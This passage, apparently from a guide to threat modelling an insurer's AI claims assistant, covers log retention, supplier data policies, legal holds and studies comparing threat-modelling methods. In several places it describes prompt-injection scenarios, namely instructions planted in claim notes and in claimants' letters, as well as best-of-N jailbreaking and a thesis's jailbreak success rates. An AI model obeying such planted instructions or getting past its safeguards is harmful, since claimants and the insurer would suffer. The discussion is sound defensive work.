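A reference to a retrieved passage consists of the document's number, its version, the position of the passage and a hash of the text. It takes up about a line, whereas the passage may run to a page. If the log stores the reference instead of the passage, it holds no second copy of the medical report. An investigator has to open the report in the claims system, where the usual permissions apply, and if the insurer deletes the report, there is no copy to delete from the log.

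References become unreliable when their sources change. The document team may correct the policy wording, or the search team may rebuild the index with shorter passages, so that "passage 3" now contains different words. An investigator can tell from the hash that the text has changed, but can't recover the original wording from it. References therefore work only if the source system keeps old versions for at least as long as the log refers to them.

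Someone may also change a source deliberately. An employee who planted an instruction in a claim note could remove it once the assistant had acted on it, and if the log held only a reference to the note, the best evidence would be gone. The insurer should keep full copies of the passages from any conversation in which the assistant asked to use a tool or a check blocked something. These conversations are a small share of the total, and investigators are most likely to need them.

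Anyone who has the hash of a short text such as "claim refused" can recover the text by hashing a few likely phrases and comparing the results. A hash that includes a secret key prevents this.

Storing a reference to the system prompt instead of its text adds very little overhead. The developers keep each version of the prompt until the last record that refers to it has expired. A reference to the model version is much less useful, because the supplier may withdraw that version and a model can give different answers to the same input. If the insurer may have to prove what the assistant told a handler, it has to store the answer itself.

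### Deleting every copy

Deleting a record from the main log often leaves it in several other places. The handler's saved conversation has the same text, as may the monitoring company, the supplier and last week's backup. Developers also copy odd conversations into fault reports and test files, where no schedule applies to them. The longest a record can survive in the insurer's own systems is roughly

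*longest survival* = *period in the live log* + *period for which backups last*

so a 30-day log with 35-day backups may hold a conversation for 65 days. If the insurer restores a backup after a failure, it has to run the deletion again, or expired records will come back.

The schedule doesn't cover exported data. Anthropic's *API and data retention* notes that once a customer exports telemetry (measurements and records of what the software did) to another service, that service's retention and access rules apply. The insurer must therefore set a separate retention period with the monitoring company.

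A team can easily test whether logs are deleted on schedule by planting a fake conversation containing a nonsense phrase, waiting until it should have expired, and searching every system for the phrase. Outside companies may have to search their own systems and confirm the result.

### Legal limits in both directions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, sets no fixed retention period. Its data minimisation principle limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. Its storage limitation principle allows a company to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. UK law has the same two principles. Copying a whole medical report into a log so that engineers can check whether the search works would probably breach data minimisation, since a document number would be enough.

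The EU's AI Act sets minimum periods for keeping logs from systems that it classes as high-risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule that providers (the companies that develop such a system or sell it under their own name) must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both articles make an exception where other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The German blog datenschutz notizen describes the six months as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. A company that wants to keep personal data for longer still needs a purpose that justifies it.

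These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, and according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk systems in products covered by EU safety law will follow on 2 August 2028. The amending regulation keeps the six-month minimum. It also allows the Commission's AI Office to order companies under its supervision to retain any data it considers necessary to check compliance, regardless of their own retention schedules.

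The claims assistant is probably not high-risk. Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not help with claims on existing policies. If the insurer used a similar assistant to price health cover for customers in the EU, it would have to keep the logs, but it might not need the full text of every prompt, because the Act focuses on events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. Financial institutions must keep these logs as part of the documentation that EU financial services law already requires, so that law may also affect how long an insurer must keep them.

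New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial firms, which also requires an asset inventory, requires insurers and other covered firms to keep, for at least five years, records that let them reconstruct material financial transactions. They must also keep, for at least three years, audit trails for detecting and responding to serious cybersecurity events. They must securely dispose of nonpublic information they no longer need, unless a law requires them to keep it. The record of a payment that a handler approved through the assistant could fall under the five-year rule, while the abandoned draft of a letter probably falls under the disposal rule.

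### What model suppliers keep

The insurer's schedule doesn't apply to prompts that the supplier holds. Suppliers usually keep some of them to look for abuse, commonly for about 30 days. OpenAI gives that as the default for its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, and so does Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. Cloud companies that host several developers' models have different rules for different models (see AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*). Microsoft stores samples of prompts that its monitoring flags as suspicious for employees to review, but its data privacy page doesn't say how long it keeps them.

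The table gives the terms for business customers as of late 2026. Zero data retention means the supplier doesn't store prompts or answers after handling a request.

| Supplier | Usual retention for safety monitoring | Zero-retention option | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days | With OpenAI's approval | Images that may show child sexual abuse; flagged content on some models, after written notice |
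| Anthropic | Up to 30 days | By agreement | Flagged content for up to 2 years; 30 days for the most capable models |
| Google Cloud | Flagged prompts for up to 90 days; customers with a Master Agreement are exempt by default | Customer must also change several settings | All prompts to some Anthropic and OpenAI models for up to 30 days |
| AWS | Flagged traffic to most OpenAI models for up to 30 days | A setting, or a request to AWS for OpenAI models | All traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days |
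| Microsoft | Samples of suspicious prompts, with no stated period | With Microsoft's approval | Automated review continues without storage |

Features that store data have their own retention periods. One of OpenAI's main interfaces keeps responses for at least 30 days by default, and OpenAI's Conversations feature keeps them until the customer deletes them. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists what a customer must do or avoid. Google's Gemini models cache customers' data for up to 24 hours unless someone turns caching off. Queries that the platform sends to Google Search stay in logs for up to three days, and a customer can prevent this only by not using the search feature.

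A developer can therefore cause data to be stored despite a zero-retention agreement by adding a single feature that the agreement doesn't cover. Anthropic warns customers with these agreements not to rely on its API to block such features. The insurer should treat a new API feature like a new tool, and have someone check what it stores before the developers switch it on.

Retention terms are stricter for the strongest models. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its Mythos-class models, which include Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse is visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. A system that examines each prompt alone may not detect the attack. By default,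 no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations, and a log that reviewers can't alter records any access.

Many regulated companies found this hard to accept. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative in which the monitoring data stays in the customer's cloud storage. Anthropic's software analyses it there and sends any warnings to the customer's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) had previewed a similar arrangement in August called Private Safety Processing, which also checks for patterns across conversations without giving OpenAI's employees access to them.

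Under both schemes, "zero retention" refers only to the supplier's storage. The conversations still exist for a time in an account that the customer owns and pays for. If the insurer joined either scheme, it would need to add this copy to its inventory with an owner, a label and access rules. It would gain control over the copy and become responsible for protecting it.

Settings can also change without the right people noticing. On Amazon's Bedrock service, a customer can choose zero retention, and AWS then blocks requests to any model that requires storage. But InfoQ (2026) reported that changes to the retention setting appear in a different stream of audit events from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a security team watching only the usual stream would miss them. On Microsoft's service, an approved customer can confirm that storage is off by checking that the "ContentLogging" property is "false".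 The insurer's engineers could check such a setting automatically every day.

Whoever has the contract with the supplier controls these options. A guide from the Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in that state, says that when a product reaches a model through an API, the product's maker chooses the retention setting, not the user. The insurer built its own assistant, so it can negotiate with the supplier directly. If it had bought a finished one, it would have to ask which terms the seller had agreed to. The guide also warns that abuse logs may be kept even when the main retention setting is zero, so the insurer should ask about both.

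### When a court suspends the schedule

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erased deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days, but now it had to keep them for a lawsuit that didn't involve the users. The order also covered API customers, except those with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI didn't store their conversations.

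OpenAI objected, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. In October the court approved an agreement that ended the general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to hold the logs it had already set aside and keep preserving logs from certain accounts that the news publishers had identified. In November, Wang ordered it to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. Those conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so ordinary logs can become evidence in a lawsuit without any special order to keep them.

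A court can therefore override a company's retention period, and only data that the company never stores is safely out of reach. But once the insurer expects a lawsuit, it has to keep the relevant records, and US courts can penalise a company that fails to take reasonable steps to do so.

A legal hold can be narrow if the metadata includes the claim number, because the lawyer can then suspend deletion for one disputed claim while everything else expires as usual. Without that field, the insurer might have to stop all deletion because it couldn't tell which conversations were relevant. The instruction to suspend deletion also has to reach the supplier and the monitoring company before their own deletion schedules run.

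### How far classification settles the matter

Once every part has a label, an owner and a purpose, software can handle nearly all of the insurer's million records a year without human review. The records that still need review include most of those that people will later argue about.

Free text is hard to classify because nobody knows in advance what a handler will type. A question labelled internal might include a colleague's suspicion that a named customer is lying about an injury. It is safest to treat everything people type as restricted in the log and give it a short retention period. The engineers then need permission to read thousands of ordinary questions, and waiting for it will sometimes delay a repair.

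Legal duties can also conflict over the same record. A customer might ask the insurer to erase their personal data while complaining about how it handled their insurance claim. The GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions for data a company needs for legal claims or must keep by law. The insurer can delete the handler's question and keep the approval of the payment, but someone has to judge whether the complaint is likely to become a legal claim. The classification only identifies who should make that judgement with the lawyer.

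Incidents that surface slowly are the hardest case. A claimant might send forty letters over five months, each with a slightly different hidden instruction, until one works. If the log keeps full text for 30 days, it will contain only the last few attempts. Investigators can use the references to find the earlier letters, provided they are still in the claims file. Hashes won't help connect the letters, since even a small change in wording produces a completely different hash.

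Keeping full passages for a year whenever the assistant requested an action would cover the letters that almost worked. It would miss a letter that only made the assistant understate an injury's severity, because that conversation would look routine. The head of claims could cover those letters too by keeping every passage for a year, but that would create a second copy of a year's worth of medical reports. The head of claims accepts the risk and records the reason.

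### The retention table for the claims assistant

The table lists the insurer's decisions. The retention periods are illustrative, and a real company would have to check them against its own contracts and the law where it operates. The application will send the monitoring company only metadata, without claim numbers. The engineering manager's team can ask to see the text of a faulty conversation in the insurer's own log. Once the lawyer has confirmed that no legal hold applies, the head of claims will tell the monitoring company to delete the conversations it already has.

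| Record | Owner | Purpose | Who may read it | Illustrative period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata and document references | Head of claims | Trace incidents | Security team; engineers without claim numbers | 3 years |
| System prompt and template versions | Product manager | Reconstruct what the model received | Developers, security team | Until the last record that refers to them expires |
| Handlers' questions | Head of claims | Investigate faults | Named engineers, on request | 30 days |
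| Retrieved passages, routine conversations | Owner of each document | None that needs a copy | Nobody | Reference only |
| Retrieved passages, after a tool request or blocked action | Head of claims | Investigate injected instructions | Security team, with approval | 1 year |
| Requests to edit claims, results and approvals | Head of claims | Show who changed what | Claims managers, auditors | 7 years after the claim closes |
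| Answers that handlers didn't use | Head of claims | Investigate faults | Named engineers, on request | 30 days |
| Answers that handlers saved to a claim or sent | Head of claims; head of customer service for emails | Show what the insurer decided and told customers | Staff with access to the claim | 7 years after the claim closes |
| Saved conversations | Head of claims | Let handlers ask follow-up questions | The same handler | 30 days for each message |
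| Metadata at the monitoring company | Head of claims | Detect failures and slow responses | Engineers, monitoring company's staff | 90 days |
| Prompts and answers at the supplier | Head of claims | Detect abuse | Supplier's reviewers, for flagged content | 30 days, or zero if the supplier agrees; longer for flagged content |
| Test cases made from real conversations | Product manager | Test new versions | Developers | 1 year, with personal details removed and the head of claims' approval |
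| Backups of all the insurer's own records | Owner of each record | Recover from failures | Backup team | 35 days |
| Records under a legal hold | Owner of each record | Preserve evidence | Lawyer and people the lawyer names | Until the lawyer lifts the hold |

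## Evidence that the method works, and the case against starting with assets

The insurer listed fifteen assets and gave each an owner and a label before it looked for threats. Adam Shostack, who developed the four questions that many teams use, thinks this is usually the wrong order. The few experiments on threat modelling are mostly small, and they support parts of both positions.

### Shostack's case for starting with the system

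Starting with assets was once standard advice. Microsoft's older guidance, *Chapter 3 – Threat Modeling*, makes "Identify assets" the first of six stages. Shostack's 2014 book argued against this. Its chapter on the subject, O'Reilly's *Strategies for Threat Modeling*, compares focusing on assets, attackers and software, and concludes that software is usually the best choice.

One problem is that "asset" has several meanings. *Assets, Again*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, gives three: things a team wants to protect, things attackers care about, and stepping stones to something else. At the insurer, a medical report is something to protect, while the credential for the email tool is a stepping stone. Other people use the word for any box on the diagram, such as a web server, a usage that Microsoft's *Security Briefs* warns against. People in a meeting about assets can therefore list different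 kinds of things for some time without noticing.

The meanings of "asset" also differ in practice. After Russian hackers got into US government systems through software from a company called SolarWinds, a news article speculated that they might have taken nuclear secrets, vaccine data or weapons plans. In *The Asset Trap*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack doesn't claim to know what the hackers wanted, but his guess is DKIM keys, which mail servers use to sign outgoing email. Anyone with those keys could forge a message from an official that passed every check, yet few organisations would think to list them as assets. People guess at attackers' aims from their own backgrounds, so a list of valuable things will contain the same guesses.

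A more serious objection comes from *Should I Start Threat Modeling from Assets?* (Shostack, 2014), which argues that no set of steps turns assets into threats. At best, a team can use the list to decide what to look for in a model of its software, so it might as well begin by making the model. It will still need another method to find the threats. The list may help to rank them afterwards, but that is no reason to make it first.

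Shostack's example is a retail bank, where the obvious asset is money. Money moves between accounts only in the general ledger, but nearly everything the bank runs can reach the ledger, including its website, card systems and tax software. A team that starts with the ledger and lists every route to the money therefore ends up with a model of the bank's software, at greater expense than necessary because it had to bring in people who could explain the business processes.

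Shostack + Friends Blog also asks, about a plan that a security manager had sent in for comment, what purpose classifying the assets serves and how thorough the list has to be. A team that isn't working on the company's network doesn't need to list the network's parts, because somebody else is responsible for them.

### The reply for AI systems

Gunnar Peterson, who reviewed the book, thought its approach suited software companies better than banks, hospitals or supply chains. In those organisations, Peterson found that talking about accounts, confidential data and suppliers' access got people interested more easily, let more of the organisation take part, and made it easier to connect each threat to its effect on the business.

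Shostack replied that people who build software for a bank should still begin with the software, because that is what they know best. An AI system weakens this assumption. Code determines most of what ordinary software does, so developers who know the code know the system. The claims assistant's behaviour also depends on text that arrives after the developers have finished, much of it from strangers, so a developer could know every line of the application without knowing what is in the claims files.

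The insurer also avoided part of the objection by making its list from tracing a request through the assistant, rather than by discussing what was valuable. The email credential, the insurer's nearest equivalent to a DKIM key, is in the inventory because a request used it, so nobody had to guess that an attacker would want it. Shostack is right that such a list turns into a model of the software, but that helped the insurer, which needed the model anyway.

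In most threat models, classification only helps to rank the results. An AI application can also enforce the labels while it runs, which is a reason to classify content even if doing so never reveals a threat.

Shostack's main point still holds. The insurer's team found the threats by following flows on the diagram and by using OWASP's questions, STRIDE and the Intel method, not from its inventory. A diagram without labels would also have shown conversations going to the monitoring company. The labels and the list of owners showed that those conversations were restricted and that nobody with authority over them had approved the copying. Shostack + Associates would count this as risk management, which is often a job for risk staff or lawyers, while engineers and security staff look for the threats.

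Shostack and Peterson agree that assets are a good way to connect a threat to its effect on the business, but they disagree about when to discuss assets. In Shostack's experience, assets come up once somebody has found a problem in the software. He also accepts that the right starting point depends on who is asking, and that a consultant working for senior managers may have to start with the money because the managers don't know how their systems fit together. The Threat Modeling Manifesto warns against paying too much attention to assets, but gives the same warning about adversaries and techniques.

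A team of four that wrote its own prototype should probably follow Shostack's advice and sketch the system first, then write labels on the sketch. An early asset list would help the insurer more, because its developers can't judge the contents of the claims files. Neither should spend long on entries such as reputation or staff morale. Shostack's book lists them as examples of assets, but warns that a "chasm" separates them from any threat a team can mitigate. A second edition, subtitled *Designing for Security in an AI World*, is due in January 2027.

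### Ranking assets before looking for threats

The closest thing to a test of this disagreement comes from the vehicle industry. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) compared ordinary STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant that some of them had helped to invent. Ordinary STRIDE is "risk-last" because a team finds threats and then ranks them. In eSTRIDE, which is "risk-first", the team draws a data-flow diagram, adds the important assets, and records how much each one's confidentiality, integrity and availability matter. The team then looks only for threats to the properties that matter most.

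The system in the first trial let a truck driver or technician update the truck's electronics from a phone. In Tuma and colleagues' example, integrity is a high priority for the update software, while confidentiality and availability are low priorities. An eSTRIDE team therefore follows the software from its online store to the truck and looks for ways to alter it. The team can ignore ways to read or delay it. The insurer used its labels similarly to remove threats.

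Two teams of experienced staff from one manufacturer analysed the same design. Each team had three hours of training and up to six hours to complete the analysis.

| | Ordinary STRIDE | eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|
| People in the team | 3 | 4, including a trainee |
| Threats reported | 27 | 13 |
| Correct | 12 | 13 |
| Incorrect | 0 | 0 |
| Too vague to judge | 15 | 0 |
| Correct and high priority | 4 | 8 |
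| Correct and medium or low priority | 8 | 5 |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 |

The eSTRIDE team found twice as many high-priority threats as the STRIDE team, including all four that the STRIDE team found. It found one of them on the first day while discussing what the assets were worth, before it began looking for threats. That is a small piece of evidence against the claim that talking about assets never reveals a threat. But the eSTRIDE team took longer over its diagram and didn't find the important threats any sooner. The STRIDE team had found three of its four by the end of the first day.

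Both teams had 100% precision, the share of reported threats that are correct. That score favours ordinary STRIDE, because the calculation leaves out that team's fifteen vague entries, such as "The phone can be hacked", with no explanation of how. If vague entries counted as wrong, the STRIDE team's precision would be 12 out of 27, or 44%.

A comparison of two teams can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people using it. The eSTRIDE team had an extra member and may have tried harder because it knew the technique was new. In the other team, one person arrived half an hour late on the last day. The researchers also chose the teams and judged the results, although the company's experts checked their judgements. A longer version of the study, *Finding security threats that matter* (2021), added a company that tests self-driving technology, whose staff were new to security.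 Across both companies and 15 participants, eSTRIDE again produced about the same total number of threats as the other method, but twice as many important ones. Security expertise made only a small difference.

These results favour deciding what matters before looking for threats. They don't favour listing assets before drawing the system, since the eSTRIDE teams drew it first and wrote the assets on the drawing. eSTRIDE also assumes that the worst threats are found near the most important assets, which the study didn't test. A system prompt that nobody had marked as important would be an exception.

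Risk-first methods also have some field evidence. Tuma and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Stevens, Votipka and Redmiles taught 25 practitioners a method adapted from nineteenth-century military planning. The practitioners produced very accurate results and still considered threat modelling useful 120 days later. The study didn't compare the method with another, so it can't show whether the order of the steps affected the results.

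### How many threats STRIDE misses

Precision says nothing about the threats a team overlooks. Recall measures those. If *TP* is the number of correct threats a team reports, *FP* the number of incorrect ones and *FN* the number it misses, then:

- precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*)
- recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*)

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured both for STRIDE. Over three successive years of a course, 57 master's students in computer science analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers. The system had no security features in the first two years. In the third year, the students added login checks and access rules before analysing it.

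| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 41, in 10 teams | 16, in 4 teams |
| Precision | 81% | 76% |
| Recall | 36% | 31% |
| Correct threats per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |

About four in five reported threats were correct, but the teams missed roughly two thirds of the threats they could have found. The hourly rate for the first two years covers only the time spent finding threats, and falls to 0.9 if the time spent writing them up is included. Results varied widely between teams. One found 53 of 55 threats, while another found 8 of 60, and teams that spent longer on the work did no better.

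The students rated STRIDE as easy or of normal difficulty, and didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. This should worry the insurer more than the choice of starting point, because a team that has filled in a table of nine threats, with an owner beside each, will feel that it has finished even if it has missed others.

The participants were students rather than professionals, though they had more training than Microsoft's own staff usually received at the time. To measure recall, the researchers counted a threat as missed if it was in a published catalogue, applied to the system and didn't appear in the team's report. A threat outside the catalogue couldn't count as found or missed, so the study doesn't show how well STRIDE users would spot prompt injection.

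Other manual methods show a similar pattern. *Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws* (2019) tested a checklist for finding design flaws and measured precision of 92.6% and recall of 50.4%. Participants found 11.5 flaws an hour, a far higher rate than the students using STRIDE achieved, probably because identifying a flaw doesn't require working out a realistic attack. The paper suggests that high precision and low recall may be typical of manual design analysis.

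In the third year of the STRIDE study, the students wrote security requirements for login and access before and after using STRIDE. Their first requirements mostly concerned information, such as who could read or change a news story. They paid much less attention to the services that handled it, and assumed that login would somehow work. After using STRIDE, they also covered services, protected passwords in transit and planned for a control to fail. Shostack would predict this pattern in people who think about valuable information before they examine the system.

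In the second attempt, some requirements now referred to a database instead of the information in it, which Scandariato and colleagues attribute to the use of data-flow diagrams. A rule about one database wouldn't protect the same information once the system copied it elsewhere. This is a good reason to keep an inventory of content beside the diagram for an assistant that copies text into indexes, logs and a supplier's computers. The study had four teams and no comparison group, so both observations are only suggestive.

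### Whether diagrams help

Teams on both sides of the argument draw data-flow diagrams, so it matters whether the diagrams help. In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) tested this with 24 master's students. Each student answered six questions about one application using its code and a short description. In another session, they answered six questions about a similar application and also had a diagram. Half the students had the diagram in the first week and half in the second, so practice couldn't explain the difference between results with and without it.

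The students scored an average of 6.75 out of 9 with a diagram and 4.79 without one, and took about the same time (35 and 34 minutes). The largest gain was on a question about which other services a particular service connects to, where the average score doubled from 0.875 to 1.75 out of 2. With the diagram, students could answer it by following the arrows instead of having to recognise three different ways of making a connection in the code.

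The diagrams didn't help students point to the lines of code that proved their answers. Students scored 2.71 out of 9 on this with a diagram and 3.08 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who often used the links from the diagram to the code did much better than those who didn't, but they chose to use the links, so they may have been more careful students.

The experiment tested whether people understood a system, not whether they could find threats to it. The questions asked for facts such as a port number or whether a connection was encrypted. The diagrams were also generated from code by software, and they marked security features in detail. A team sketching an assistant on a whiteboard won't have anything so complete, and a wrong diagram might be worse than no diagram. Still, finding an unexpected connection is how the insurer would notice a monitoring service that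 nobody had mentioned.

Tuma and colleagues cite one experiment that did measure threats. In 2013, Labunets and colleagues compared a visual method with a written one, again with students. The visual method was better for finding threats, and the written one was slightly better for working out security requirements. That result fits using a diagram to find threats and a table to make decisions.

### ThreatFinderAI

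Automation might reduce the number of missed threats, since software can check every entry in a long catalogue. But early in STRIDE's history, according to Scandariato and colleagues, a prototype of Microsoft's tool generated a very long list of threats that users had to cut down, and its replacement no longer generated the list. Jawad, Assal and Jaskolka interviewed 15 people about the reports that two automated tools produce. They note that earlier research had mostly examined the tools' features rather than whether anyone could act on their reports.

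*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes ThreatFinderAI, an asset-based tool that partly automates threat modelling for AI systems. The user chooses the asset and the security property that matter most, then draws the system using 72 symbols for things like training data or a model. The software takes the asset list from the drawing, much as Shostack would prefer, and looks up related threats in catalogues, including OWASP's and MITRE's. The user decides which threats apply.

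In the main test, four experts identified 44 threats to a platform for sharing clinical data and training models on that data. The tool's collection held 96 threats, including all 44. Seven people without security training then used the tool on the same platform, and the experts judged their work. Four of the seven (two data scientists, a software graduate and a pharmacist) found all the relevant threats.

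| Participant's background | Usability score out of 100 | Found all relevant threats? |
|---|---|---|
| Data science | 55 | Yes |
| Data science | 70 | Yes |
| Software systems | 85 | Yes |
| Software systems | 52.5 | No |
| Information systems | 52.5 | No |
| Pharmacy | 75 | Yes |
| Law | 45 | No |

The usability scores average about 62, which the researchers call acceptable. Finding every relevant threat is impressive for a pharmacist, but the tool already listed all 44, so the participants only had to recognise them. Someone who accepted all 96 threats would also have found every relevant one, with a precision of only 46% by the experts' standard. Von der Assen and colleagues don't report how many irrelevant threats the participants kept, although they say that users still have to discard some. The study had no control group, so we don't know how the same people would have done with a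 printed copy of the catalogue.

The second test was a case study at a law firm that wanted a language model to draft objection letters. The tool listed ten assets from the drawing. The firm's priority was the confidentiality of customer data, which narrowed the list to four: customer information, case files, the model's input and its output. The tool suggested six threats to the customer information. The user excluded the three that arise only during model development, leaving leaks through the prompt, sensitive material in the output, and theft from the existing customer database.

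This example shows how quickly priorities can shorten a list, but also how they can leave out a relevant threat. None of the three remaining threats is prompt injection, although the case files came from another company's service and could have contained instructions. The firm had decided that integrity mattered less because an adviser would check each letter, so nothing in the filter's criteria would have kept threats that begin with altered text. One of the recommended controls was to log the model's input and output, which would create a new copy of the customer data that needs its own entry, owner and retention period.

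The tool can also estimate losses. An expert guesses the lowest and highest number of events in ten years and the lowest and highest cost of each, and says how confident they are in those ranges. The software turns the guesses into probability distributions, draws 100,000 random combinations and reports the results. For the law firm, in Swiss francs, they were:

| Event | Guessed number in ten years | Guessed cost of each | Middle estimate | Pessimistic estimate |
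|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection fine | 0 to 2 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 139,647 | 233,629 |
| Loss of customers | 0 to 5 | 100,000 to 500,000 | 1,822,151 | 2,667,088 |
| Legal dispute | 0 to 1 | 200,000 to 300,000 | 292,027 | 582,141 |

The exact figures are misleading because they all depend on the guesses. von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that there isn't enough data on AI risks to check the estimates. The results also seem inconsistent with the inputs. Losing customers five times at 500,000 francs each would cost 2.5 million, which should be close to the worst case, but the tool's pessimistic estimate is higher. Only one legal dispute is expected, yet the pessimistic estimate for it is almost twice the highest guess. The insurer would do better to use the ranges to start a discussion than to put the totals in a budget.

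ThreatFinderAI looks up threats that people have already catalogued, so its results don't show how often a language model would miss real threats or invent false ones if asked to write a threat list from scratch.

*Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, a master's thesis from the University of Tartu (Karagjaur, 2025), presents an asset-based threat model and compares its list of seven system assets with a real model, Mistral Small 3.1. The list scored 0.93 out of 1 for completeness because the real system fully matched all but one of the assets. Karagjaur also tried 100 prompts designed to get past the model's safety training. Of those that applied, 78% produced harmful output, and 70% still did with the official safeguard switched on. The first result shows that the list describes one real system fairly well, and the second shows that one of the threats is real.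 Neither shows that the list helps analysts find more threats.

### Testing the order, and checking a finished threat model

None of these studies tests the insurer's order, which puts owners and classifications first, against another order on an AI system. eSTRIDE comes closest, but its teams didn't assign owners, and the published comparison is about vehicles. The case for naming owners early therefore rests on practical reasons, not measurements.

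A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could give twenty teams the same claims assistant and the same number of hours. Half would begin by assigning owners and labels, and half by drawing a diagram. Beforehand, people outside the teams would plant flaws and rate how serious each was. The useful measures would be how many of the serious flaws each team found, and how many of its findings led to a decision by someone with the authority to make it. Counting all threats equally would miss the main benefit claimed for either order.

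Meanwhile, a team can estimate how much it has missed by having two people or groups search separately. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. If one group finds *n₁* correct threats, the other finds *n₂*, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is:

*N* ≈ *n₁* × *n₂* / *m*

At the truck manufacturer, the two teams found 12 and 13 correct threats, with 6 in common, which gives an estimated total of 12 × 13 / 6 = 26. Together they had found 19, so perhaps seven were still missing, and each team alone had found about half. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every threat is equally easy to find. In practice, obvious threats tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. The eSTRIDE team also skipped some minor threats on purpose, which raises the estimate.

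Suppose one of the insurer's engineers finds eight threats and another finds nine, with six in common. The estimated total is 12, and they have already found 11. If they have only three in common, the estimated total is 24 and they have found 14, so they should keep looking. A language model could write one of the two lists, as long as someone removes any threats that don't apply before comparing the lists.
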